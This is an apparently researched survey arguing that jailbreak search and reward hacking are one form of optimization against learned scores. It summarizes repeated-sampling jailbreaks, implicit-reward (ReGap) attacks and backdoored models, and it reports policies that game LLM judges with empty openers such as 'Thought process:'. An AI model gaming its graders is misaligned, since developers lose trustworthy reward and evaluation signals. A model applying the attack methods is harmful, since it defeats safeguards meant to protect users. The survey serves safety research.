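# Jailbreak Search and Reward Hacking as One Kind of Optimization Pressure

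## Two searches against learned scores, and the claim that they are one

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Reward hacking happens when, during training, a model earns a high score from its grader in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. Attackers find jailbreaks by trying many prompts on a finished model, and reward hacks emerge in training as a grader scores many outputs. Researchers have connected the two since at least 2021. The full claim is that they are one process, in which a search exploits the errors in a learned score. If so, defenses, detection methods and theorems developed for one search should also apply to the other.

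In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran the jailbreak search in about its simplest form. They took 159 harmful requests from a standard test set and sent each one to a model repeatedly, with new random changes to its characters each time. Another language model graded each reply for harm, and the search stopped when the grader flagged a reply or after 10,000 tries. The researchers then checked the flagged replies by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. It complied with 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. The successful prompts had little special about them, and when sent again they produced a harmful reply only about one time in five.

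Those models are old, and the same kind of search now costs far more against the best-defended ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a search for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that an attacker using their tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, while $58 was enough for Grok 4.5.

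*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other search, which the researchers found by accident while training a model on reasoning problems. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded each response by comparing it with a reference answer to the question. The model being trained received a reward of 1 if the grader output YES, meaning the response matched the reference, and 0 if it output NO. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model had stopped solving the problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader still marked as correct. In a separate test on grade-school arithmetic problems, the grader accepted "Thought process:" as the right answer 90.9% of the time.

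### How the scores are made and searched

The *proxy score* is the number that a search maximizes, and the *true aim* is what the designers wanted that number to measure. In the arithmetic example, the proxy score is the grader's YES and the true aim is a correct solution.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples or preferences so that it refuses harmful requests. A language model gives every possible response some probability and then draws one. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, describes safety training as raising the odds of safe responses relative to unsafe ones. The unsafe responses remain possible. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 responses to each harmful request, leaving the request unchanged, and an automatic evaluator found at least one unsafe response for half of the requests.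 Simple keyword matching put the figure at 100%, so the result depends heavily on the evaluation method. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, then at least one of *n* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand, a thousand tries give a 63% chance of success.

A *reward model* gives each response a numerical score. People, or another AI, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model is trained to give the preferred response the higher score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual assumption that the probability of preferring response A to response B equals 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), where *r* is the reward. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, people should prefer A about 88% of the time.

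Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to maximize that number. The model in training is called the *policy*, because for this purpose it is a rule that gives each prompt a distribution over responses. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective as

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model),

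where the reference model is usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability of each response, and average over the responses that the new policy gives. A policy that now always gives a response it used to give one time in a hundred has moved by log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The constant β sets the price of moving. Developers charge it because the reward model learned from responses like those of the starting policy, and its scores become less trustworthy further away.

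An *LLM judge* does a similar job without a separate numerical model. It is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs, and developers use it for evaluation and as a source of reward. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of cases in which it accepts an output it should reject.

A system can also use a reward model or judge without any training. In *best-of-n selection*, the policy draws *n* responses to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This differs from "Best-of-N jailbreaking", the attack by Hughes and colleagues, which varies the prompt and stops at the first success. "Repeated-sampling attack" is a less confusing name for that method.

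Much recent training relies on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it, the policy draws a group of responses to one prompt, and the judge scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive result, or *advantage*, more likely and the rest less likely. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used groups of eight with a judge as the only source of reward. By their formula, if the judge accepts only one response, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each gets only about 0.35. If it rejects all eight, their scores are equal and the group has no effect. An empty phrase that the judge accepts therefore has the most effect on hard problems, where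 honest attempts usually fail. In the paper's experiments, hacking occurred only on hard problems.

Lyu and colleagues also give a simple account of how a hack starts. A phrase's *propensity* is how often the policy produces it before training against the judge. Its *exposure* is its propensity times the judge's false-positive rate for that phrase, which gives the rate at which the policy collects reward for it. Their runs drew 256 responses per training step, so a phrase that appears once in a hundred responses and that the judge wrongly accepts half the time would earn a little over one undeserved reward per step.

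To study how a proxy score diverges from the true aim, researchers need to measure that aim, but human ratings are expensive. They usually replace the human raters with a large reward model, whose score is called the *gold reward*, and train a smaller reward model to imitate it and serve as the proxy. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the gold reward falls as the proxy score continues to rise.

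### Who searches, and who wants the search to succeed

Jailbreaking and policy training both try many candidates and favor the ones that score well, but they differ in what varies and who is in charge. In a mixed case, an outsider attacks a judge by altering the text it will score. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) discusses an example from web search, where someone plants a passage in a document collection so that a ranking model will put it at the top for chosen queries.

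| | Jailbreak search | Outside attack on a judge | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches | An attacker, or a tester acting as one | Someone whose text a model will score | The training algorithm |
| What varies | The prompt | The response or document | The response, through changes to the policy's weights |
| What stays fixed | The target model and the harmful request | The judge and the question | The judge or reward model, and the set of prompts |
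| Score maximized | A grader's verdict of harm, or the target's probability of complying | The judge's score | The reward, often less a KL penalty |
| Who wants it to succeed | The attacker | The outsider | The developer wants high scores for good work; nobody wants the hack |
| Who controls it | The attacker | The outsider, within any limits on what people may submit | The developer, who can change the judge, raise the penalty or stop the run |

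The row on the score omits a difference between the two searches. In policy training, the judge supplies the score and also contains the errors. A jailbreak search like the one Hughes and colleagues ran involves two learned systems. The grader supplies the score, but the errors the attacker cares about are in the target model. If the search finds a harmless reply that the grader mistakes for a harmful one, the attacker gains nothing. Describing a jailbreak as a search against one learned score therefore requires finding a score inside the target model.

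Who controls the search matters for defense. A developer who notices that responses have shrunk to a few words can stop the training run, repair the judge and restart from an earlier copy of the policy. The developer has much less control over an attacker, who can keep trying and can take the request to another company's model.

### Where the claim comes from

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues made the link early, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), writing that proxies for human goals "can be gamed by optimizers and adversaries". They imagined one neural network that has learned a measure of value and a second whose task is to maximize it. The second network has an incentive to find errors in the first, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They advised making learned reward functions robust to attack and testing them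 regularly for loopholes.

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes the argument most fully. It observes that most plans for aligning an AI system rely on a *helper* system to train or check the *main* system. Where the helper supplies the training signal, as a reward model does in RLHF, "exploiting the helper is part of the training objective of the main system". The paper rates a range of plans by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. It rates reinforcement learning on a learned reward high for incentive and overall risk, and imitation learning, in which the main system only copies demonstrations, low for incentive. The paper calls these ratings subjective and acknowledges that the "adversary" may be just gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a network's weights.

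That argument depends on the premise that helpers are easy to exploit, and much of the evidence for it came from outside language models. The evidence included image classifiers, which remained vulnerable after nearly a decade of work on defenses, and the authors' own attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, they trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games. This shows that strong average performance can coexist with gross errors that a search will find. It does not settle how badly a policy in training will exploit a reward model that people keep correcting, which researchers disagree about.

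A later FAR.AI article, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, put the same idea in terms of a "student" model that exerts adversarial pressure on a "teacher", and concluded that better robustness would help against reward hacking. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) turned the idea into a method. It used reinforcement learning to train a policy to find responses that reward models overrate, then retrained the reward models on those responses. *Adversarial training* means attacking a model and then training it on the inputs where it fails. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* makes the link in the other direction, attributing jailbreaks to errors in the reward that safety training optimized.

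Tamber and colleagues complained in 2026 that researchers still study jailbreaks, reward hacking and the poisoning of search results separately, although many of the attacks share a structure. In RLHF, they wrote, the policy "acts as an adaptive adversary". *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) makes a similar point about a model that training has made agreeable: "The training signal itself acts as the adversary." But Tamber and colleagues' own unified treatment covers only models that score text, namely reward models and two kinds of search-ranking model. They chose these because failure is easy to define as a bad text outscoring a good one. Jailbreaks happen in open-ended generation, where Tamber and colleagues found it hard to say precisely when an attack has succeeded.

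### The claim as an argument

None of these authors sets out every step from the shared structure to shared remedies. Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Safety training and reward modeling both leave behind learned rules that favor some bad outputs.
2. Any search that maximizes the score will reach those errors, whoever runs it.
3. The amount of search has a common unit, and failure grows with it in the same way in both settings.
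4. Two searches against the same target find the same errors.

Therefore defenses, detectors and theory developed for one search carry over to the other.

Premise 1 is easy to accept for reward models and judges, given false-positive rates like those Zhao and colleagues measured. Applying it to safety training also requires treating a tendency to refuse as a kind of score.

Premise 2 is too strong as it stands. A search with a limited budget reaches an error only if it tries something close to it and is rewarded for doing so. Lyu and colleagues found that only 19 of 174,760 responses from their starting policy fell into any of 14 known families of hack, so they planted the hacks' phrases in the policy's fine-tuning data to make them more common. Even then, hacking set in during only 12 of 33 runs of 300 steps each. It never set in during three comparison runs without planted phrases, though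 these used the most vulnerable of the four judges they mainly studied. Longer or larger runs might well produce hacking. The evidence supports a weaker premise, that search reaches the errors within its range, and a policy's range may differ from an attacker's.

Premise 3 requires a common unit of search, which is hard to find. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) concludes that KL divergence, the obvious candidate, is an inadequate measure for comparing methods, because in its experiments reinforcement learning used more KL than best-of-*n* selection both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. People who study jailbreaks count tries, expert hours or dollars. Hughes and colleagues found that success grew with the number of tries roughly as a power law, though Biroli disputes that the power law is clean. The kind of search can also matter as much as the amount. *A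 Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a single persuasive message, with no search, succeeded in 7.63% of attempts against Fable 5.1, within one percentage point of the rate for a full tree search, which tries many branching revisions of a prompt.

The practical conclusion depends most on premise 4. Adversarial training repairs the errors an attack finds, so it may miss the errors a policy exploits during its own training if those are different. There is reason to expect some difference. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that attacks that use a model's gradients to build a string token by token produce text so improbable that a real policy would never sample it. Lyu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. In their 12 runs with hacking, the phrase the policy exploited first always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false-positive rate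 in only 6. Probing the judge alone and ranking phrases by how often it accepted them would therefore have identified the right phrase in only half of those runs.

Premise 4 also requires the two searches to share a target, and they usually do not. A jailbreak search attacks the finished model, while training exploits the reward model or judge. The cleanest tests come from cases where an attacker and a policy in training have both optimized against the same scorer.

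## Jailbreaks as errors in an implicit reward

Premise 1 requires the model to contain a score that jailbreaks attack. In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024), Zhihui Xie and colleagues derived such a score from the model's own probabilities. They argue that a safety-trained model behaves as if it had maximized some reward, and that jailbreaks are prompts for which this reward ranks a harmful answer above a harmless one.

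### The reward inside a trained model

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective with its KL penalty. For a prompt *x*, this is the average, over the policy's responses *y*, of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)),

where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. Now take a distribution π* that multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of the reward:

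π*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. In terms of π*, the objective is β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*. If one response's reward is 2 higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 7.4 when β is 1 and by almost 500 million when β is 0.1.

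Solving for the reward gives *r* = β log(π/π_ref) + β log *Z*(*x*). Xie and colleagues call log(π/π_ref) the *implicit reward*. It is positive for responses that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. *Z*(*x*) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. A jailbreak search changes the prompt, so *Z*(*x*) generally doesn't cancel when comparing responses across the search.

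Wang and colleagues define reward misspecification in general as a proxy's failure to preserve the order in which the true aim ranks outputs. Xie and colleagues check that order one prompt at a time, using one harmless and one harmful answer. Their measure, *ReGap*, is the difference in implicit reward:

ReGap = log(π(harmless) / π_ref(harmless)) − log(π(harmful) / π_ref(harmful)).

They read a value near or below zero as a sign of misspecification.

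Suppose the reference model gives a harmless answer a probability of 0.3 and a harmful one 0.2, and safety training changes these to 0.9 and 0.01. The implicit rewards are log 3, or about 1.1, and log 0.05, or about −3.0, so ReGap is about 4.1. An attacker adds text to the request that changes the trained model's probabilities to 0.2 for the harmless answer and 0.3 for the harmful one. If the reference probabilities stay the same, the implicit rewards are now about −0.4 and 0.4, and ReGap is about −0.8.

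The derivation applies to any fine-tuned model, as Xie and colleagues point out, because every such model is the perfect solution for some reward, namely its own log ratio. A negative ReGap therefore doesn't prove that the reward model used in training overrated the harmful answer. Training may instead have stopped too early, or the reward model may never have scored a response to a prompt of that kind.

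### The experiments of 2024

Xie and colleagues first tried ReGap on models with a known fault. Other researchers had trained five copies of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on deliberately corrupted feedback. Each copy gave harmful answers when a secret string, its *backdoor*, followed the request. For each prompt, Xie and colleagues sampled a harmless answer without the backdoor and a harmful answer with it. ReGap was negative for about 20% of prompts with no backdoor, about 40% with the other copies' backdoors, and nearly 99% with the copy's own backdoor.

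The 20% is more informative than the 99%. The model itself produced the harmful answers with the backdoor present, so they were bound to be likely there. In the 20%, the model had just produced the harmless answer, and ReGap was negative anyway. That can happen when the reference model almost never gives the harmful answer. If training raises the harmful answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, its implicit reward is 2.3, which can exceed the harmless answer's reward even though the harmless answer is far more likely.

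The researchers then built an attack that trains a language model to lower ReGap by adding text to a request. They tested it on 104 new requests and counted a success when the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The table compares the attack with AdvPrompter, an earlier attack with a similar search procedure that mainly tries to make a chosen harmful answer likely.

| Target model | ReGap attack, one try | ReGap attack, ten tries | AdvPrompter, one try | AdvPrompter, ten tries |
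|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 88.5% | 100% | 54.3% | 96.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 49.0% | 98.1% | 33.4% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 48.1% | 94.2% | 19.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 40.4% | 7.7% | 27.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.8% | 10.6% | 1.0% | 7.7% |

These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison between objectives is more useful. ReGap also distinguished successful attacks on Vicuna-13B from failed ones better than the harmful answer's probability alone did. Given one of each, ReGap ranked them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the probability.

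Two details suggest that the attack relied less on the implicit reward than the theory implies. The search gave the target model's probabilities at least 50 times the weight of the reference model's, so it mostly lowered the target's own odds of giving the harmless answer over the harmful one. It also used Llama-2-7B as the reference for every target, including Mistral-7B, which is not based on Llama 2, so for Mistral the log ratio was not the reward implied by its training.

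Without a reference model, the attack's success rate against Llama 2 fell to zero. With the much smaller TinyLlama as the reference, the attack succeeded on none of the requests at the first try but on 10.6% within ten tries. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reference keeps the search from focusing too much on making the harmless answer unlikely. An unrelated model can apparently have this effect, so the reference may help by steadying the search, whether or not it reveals what safety training rewarded.

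### Jailbreaks without a wrong reward

The main objection to the theory is that ReGap measures how training changed the probabilities of answers, while a model's behavior depends on the probabilities themselves. In a hypothetical example, the reference model responds to an unusual prompt with a harmless answer with probability 0.05 and a harmful one with probability 0.9. Safety training raises the first to 0.1 and lowers the second to 0.5. ReGap is about 1.3, so the implicit reward ranks the answers correctly, but the harmful answer is still five times as likely as the harmless one.

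This jailbreak shows that training was too weak, and the remedy is more of the same training. The formula for π* gives exactly these odds when the reward difference is 1.28 and β is 1. With the same reward and β at 0.1, the best policy would favor the harmless answer by about 20,000 to 1. In reward hacking, by contrast, the score itself is wrong, so optimizing it harder makes matters worse.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) provide a basis for the objection in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They distinguish *reward accuracy*, which is how often the log ratio favors the better of two answers, from *ranking accuracy*, which is how often the model gives the better answer a higher probability. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, since a model's output comes from its probabilities. They prove that perfect training multiplies the reference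 model's odds for the better answer by (*a*/(1 − *a*))^(1/β), where *a* is the share of raters who prefer it. If the reference model favors the worse answer strongly enough, that answer remains more probable even after perfect training.

Real training fell well short of even this limit. On one preference dataset, the chat version of Llama-2-7B ranked 40% of pairs correctly, while perfect training would typically have reached 99%. After adjusting for answer length, the figures were 53% and 97%. Chen and colleagues also trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the implicit reward in place of a separate reward model. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the model began to overfit.

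Their analysis of the DPO loss explains why. The loss for a pair starts at 0.69 and, with β at 0.1, must fall to 0.56 to correct a pair on which the reference model favors the worse answer by 18 to 1, as in the invented example. If the reference model's log odds in favor of the worse answer are 50, which is possible for long answers because differences build up over many tokens, the loss must fall to 0.007. This reasoning also applies to refusals of harmful requests, but the percentages don't, because Chen and colleagues used general preference data.

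In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, ReGap stayed positive for every attacked prompt on Llama 2, yet 11 of the 104 requests counted as successes within ten tries. Some of these may be jailbreaks without misspecification. But the keyword check may have miscounted some replies, or the model may have given a harmful answer other than the one used to compute ReGap.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) later compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the language model's internal representation of a response. They trained both kinds from the same language models on the same data. One task was to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of test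 pairs, but the underlying model could not generate any valid routes. The researchers also proved that, in general, an implicit reward can rank correct answers above all others by a fixed margin while raising their total probability by at most a constant factor. If that factor is 7.4, correct answers that start with a one-in-a-million chance rise to at most 7.4 in a million.

Their other main result is that implicit rewards can fail when the wording of answers changes. They trained both kinds of reward to favor answers that agree with a statement, then reworded the answers. The explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. This can happen because raising the probability of particular words may lower that of other words with the same meaning. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025),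 which uses the implicit reward gap to choose training data, instead presents the implicit reward as free of the distribution shift that affects explicit reward models. In Razin and colleagues' larger tests, implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated answers but matched or beat them when the subject changed, for example from chat to math.

Razin and colleagues did not test Xie and colleagues' theory directly, because they reworded answers, whereas a jailbreak changes the prompt. But their result shows that a trained policy's implicit reward can contain errors that a separate reward model, trained on the same preferences, would not have. A jailbreak search may therefore find an error that is absent from the reward model used in safety training.

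Safety training is also typically weak after the first few tokens of an answer. An answer's implicit reward is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions, which had no safety training, token by token on harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once an answer got past its opening without a refusal, the trained model continued much as the base model would have. Supplying a refusal as the opening was enough to make a base model look safe. Starting the base Llama-2-7B's replies with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

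Qi and colleagues call this a "shortcut or reward hacking scheme", because a model can earn its safety reward by learning only to open with a refusal. The label fits loosely, since the refusals deserved their high reward. But a policy that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so training has little chance to penalize them. To address this gap in training coverage, Qi and colleagues added examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal. Training then affected the model's behavior further into the answer, and the model resisted several common attacks better.

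*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it presents an exception, a model that assesses the user's intent before committing to a decision and whose training affects the whole assessment. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout the reasoning and answer on safety prompts but very low on general ones. Shallowness evidently comes from particular training methods and can be avoided. However, a large divergence shows only that training had a strong effect, not that the effect was in the right direction.

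Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. Safety training can wrongly favor a harmful answer or fail to make one unlikely enough. Only the first failure resembles the errors that reward hacking exploits.

### Whether the errors can be removed

Better data and longer training should reduce both problems. Two theorems, one about rewards and one about prompts, suggest that eliminating them is much harder.

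In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when optimizing a proxy could make things worse. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot's policies are deterministic.

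Randomness removes that safety. If the robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, its proxy reward and true reward are both 1. If it instead cleans the attic nine times out of ten and the kitchen every time, its proxy reward falls to 0.9 while its true reward rises to 1.9.

The main theorem generalizes this. Suppose the available policies include every small adjustment to the action probabilities around some starting policy. Then, unless the proxy or the true reward is the same for all policies, the pair is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions differ in direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. But if the set of policies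 is finite, at least one useful unhackable proxy ranks them differently from the true reward.

The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Although a language model's probabilities change smoothly, the main theorem does not strictly apply to it, because it has far fewer weights than possible prompts and so can't make every small adjustment independently. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy can count as hackable because of a policy that does great good but scores badly, and a search for high scores is unlikely to find such a policy. They add that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

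*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a much looser standard. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, and it counts reward hacking only when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below that policy's level. Some proxies can meet this standard, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward does. However, a policy can exploit many errors in the proxy and still earn more true reward than the base policy, in which case this standard would not count it as reward hacking.

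Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the jailbreak search instead. They describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. They assume that the ill-behaved part behaves badly on average whatever text comes before. They also assume that each sentence it produces distinguishes it from the well-behaved part by at least *d* nats on average. (Their symbol for *d* is β, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

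Under these assumptions, a prompt works like evidence about who is writing. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved part multiplies the odds in its favor by about *e*^*d*, and the model eventually continues in the same manner. The theorem states that a prompt of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / *d*

sentences can bring the model's average behavior to within ε of the ill-behaved part's, on a scale from −1 to 1. With α at one in a million, *d* at 5 and ε at 0.1, four sentences are enough. With α at one in a trillion, the attacker needs seven. Best-of-*n* selection, used here as a defense that keeps the best-behaved of *n* responses, adds log *n* to the sum in the brackets. Choosing from 100 responses costs the attacker about one more sentence.

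Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the chat version of Llama-2-13B, using traits such as disagreeableness. Since nobody can extract the ill-behaved part of a real model, they substituted a copy fine-tuned to show the trait. The chat model began to show the trait after about three sentences, close to the prediction from the fitted values. Their estimate of *d* was about five times higher for the chat model than for the model before safety training. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behavior rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

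The most doubtful assumption is that the ill-behaved part stays bad after any prompt. The theorem does not cover a model that has learned to answer hostile text with a refusal instead of continuing in the user's manner. It also leaves out external filters that check prompts and replies. Even within the theory, each refusal in a conversation counts as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh it.

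Both theorems imply that an almost perfect result leaves something to exploit. A proxy that misranks any policies can reward a change for the worse, and some prompt can bring out ill-behaved text that keeps any weight. Training with a KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the formula for π* multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so a response that was possible before training remains possible afterward.

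But the theorems concern different searches, and neither implies the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that a bad direction exists but don't estimate how long a search would take to find it. Wolf and colleagues give the length of prompt an attacker needs. Combining their result with the formula for π* gives a rough estimate of how much training lengthens that prompt. If training lowers the reward of all ill-behaved text by *R*, then α shrinks by a factor of about *e*^(*R*/β), and the attacker's prompt must grow by about *R*/(β*d*) sentences. The added length is proportional to *R*, so in this idealized setting training can make an error steadily harder to reach without ever removing it.

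## How much optimization each search applies

Premise 3 is that the amount of search can be measured in the same unit in both settings, and that failure grows with that amount in the same way. Reward-model researchers usually plot gold reward against KL divergence, while jailbreak researchers plot attack success rate against the number of tries. Both curves are regular enough to forecast from small experiments, so their shapes can be compared.

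### Gold reward against KL divergence

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI carried out the founding study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in 2022. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-*n* selection in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others.

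One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold reward was 0.48. Out of 100, a sentence about a tornado scored highest. The top proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold reward had fallen to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top response was about a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55, so the trend is clear in averages over many questions but not in a single one.

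Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gain in gold reward closely followed

*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* selection and

*d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

with α and β fitted separately for each method and reward model. (This β is not the KL penalty.) Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains.

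Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log *d*, so the peak is at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. The gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

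The KL divergence of best-of-*n* selection is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Suppose all possible responses are ranked by proxy score, and let *u* be the share that a given response beats. For a single random draw, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* draws, its density is *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1), because the other *n* − 1 draws must all score lower. Averaging the log of that density over the selected responses gives the formula. The divergence is about 1.8 nats for selection from 16 responses, 5.9 from 1,000, and 10.0 from 60,000.

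Best-of-*n* therefore overoptimizes slowly. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and fall back to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-*n* law with data only up to 1,000 samples, then tested it at 60,000 and found that it still fitted well.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward rose further before it fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. These experiments compared only two policy sizes, both from the GPT-3 family, so they provide little evidence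 about whether a far more capable policy would find more errors.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same hump in training that uses no separate reward model. They trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, using DPO and two related methods. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human one. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its reference model, and runs with a large KL budget often peaked after only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement-learning law fitted these results well, but a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* law, fitted them about as well, so the hump is better established than the exact formula.

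### Why the gold reward falls

The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name covers several effects, and not all of them can make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues used David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of these effects.

A *regressional* effect occurs when the proxy score is the gold reward plus unrelated noise. A response with a very high score is then probably both good and lucky. If the gold reward and the noise are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected gold reward at a proxy score *s* is

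*s* × variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

With equal variances, a response that scores 2 has an expected gold reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for a response that scores 1. The fraction is always positive, so selecting a higher score raises the expected gold reward however noisy the proxy is. Noise of this kind makes the expected gold reward rise by less than the proxy score, but it cannot produce the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

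An *extremal* effect occurs when the search reaches responses unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on favoring length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues expected this effect to account for most of the fall, and so for most of β. (They expected *causal* effects, in which the proxy rewards a feature that merely accompanies quality, to look much like regressional ones in their data.)

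In an *adversarial* effect, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the scaling laws might break down for models that could. A person searching for jailbreaks, by contrast, acts as an adversary from the start.

The argument about noise depends on extreme errors being rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when a search accepts only responses with a proxy score above some threshold, and that threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and very large errors are rare enough, the expected true value also grows without limit, provided that the true value has no upper bound. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge values are much more common than in a normal distribution, the expected true value falls back to its level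 before selection, because almost every response with an enormous score got it through an enormous error.

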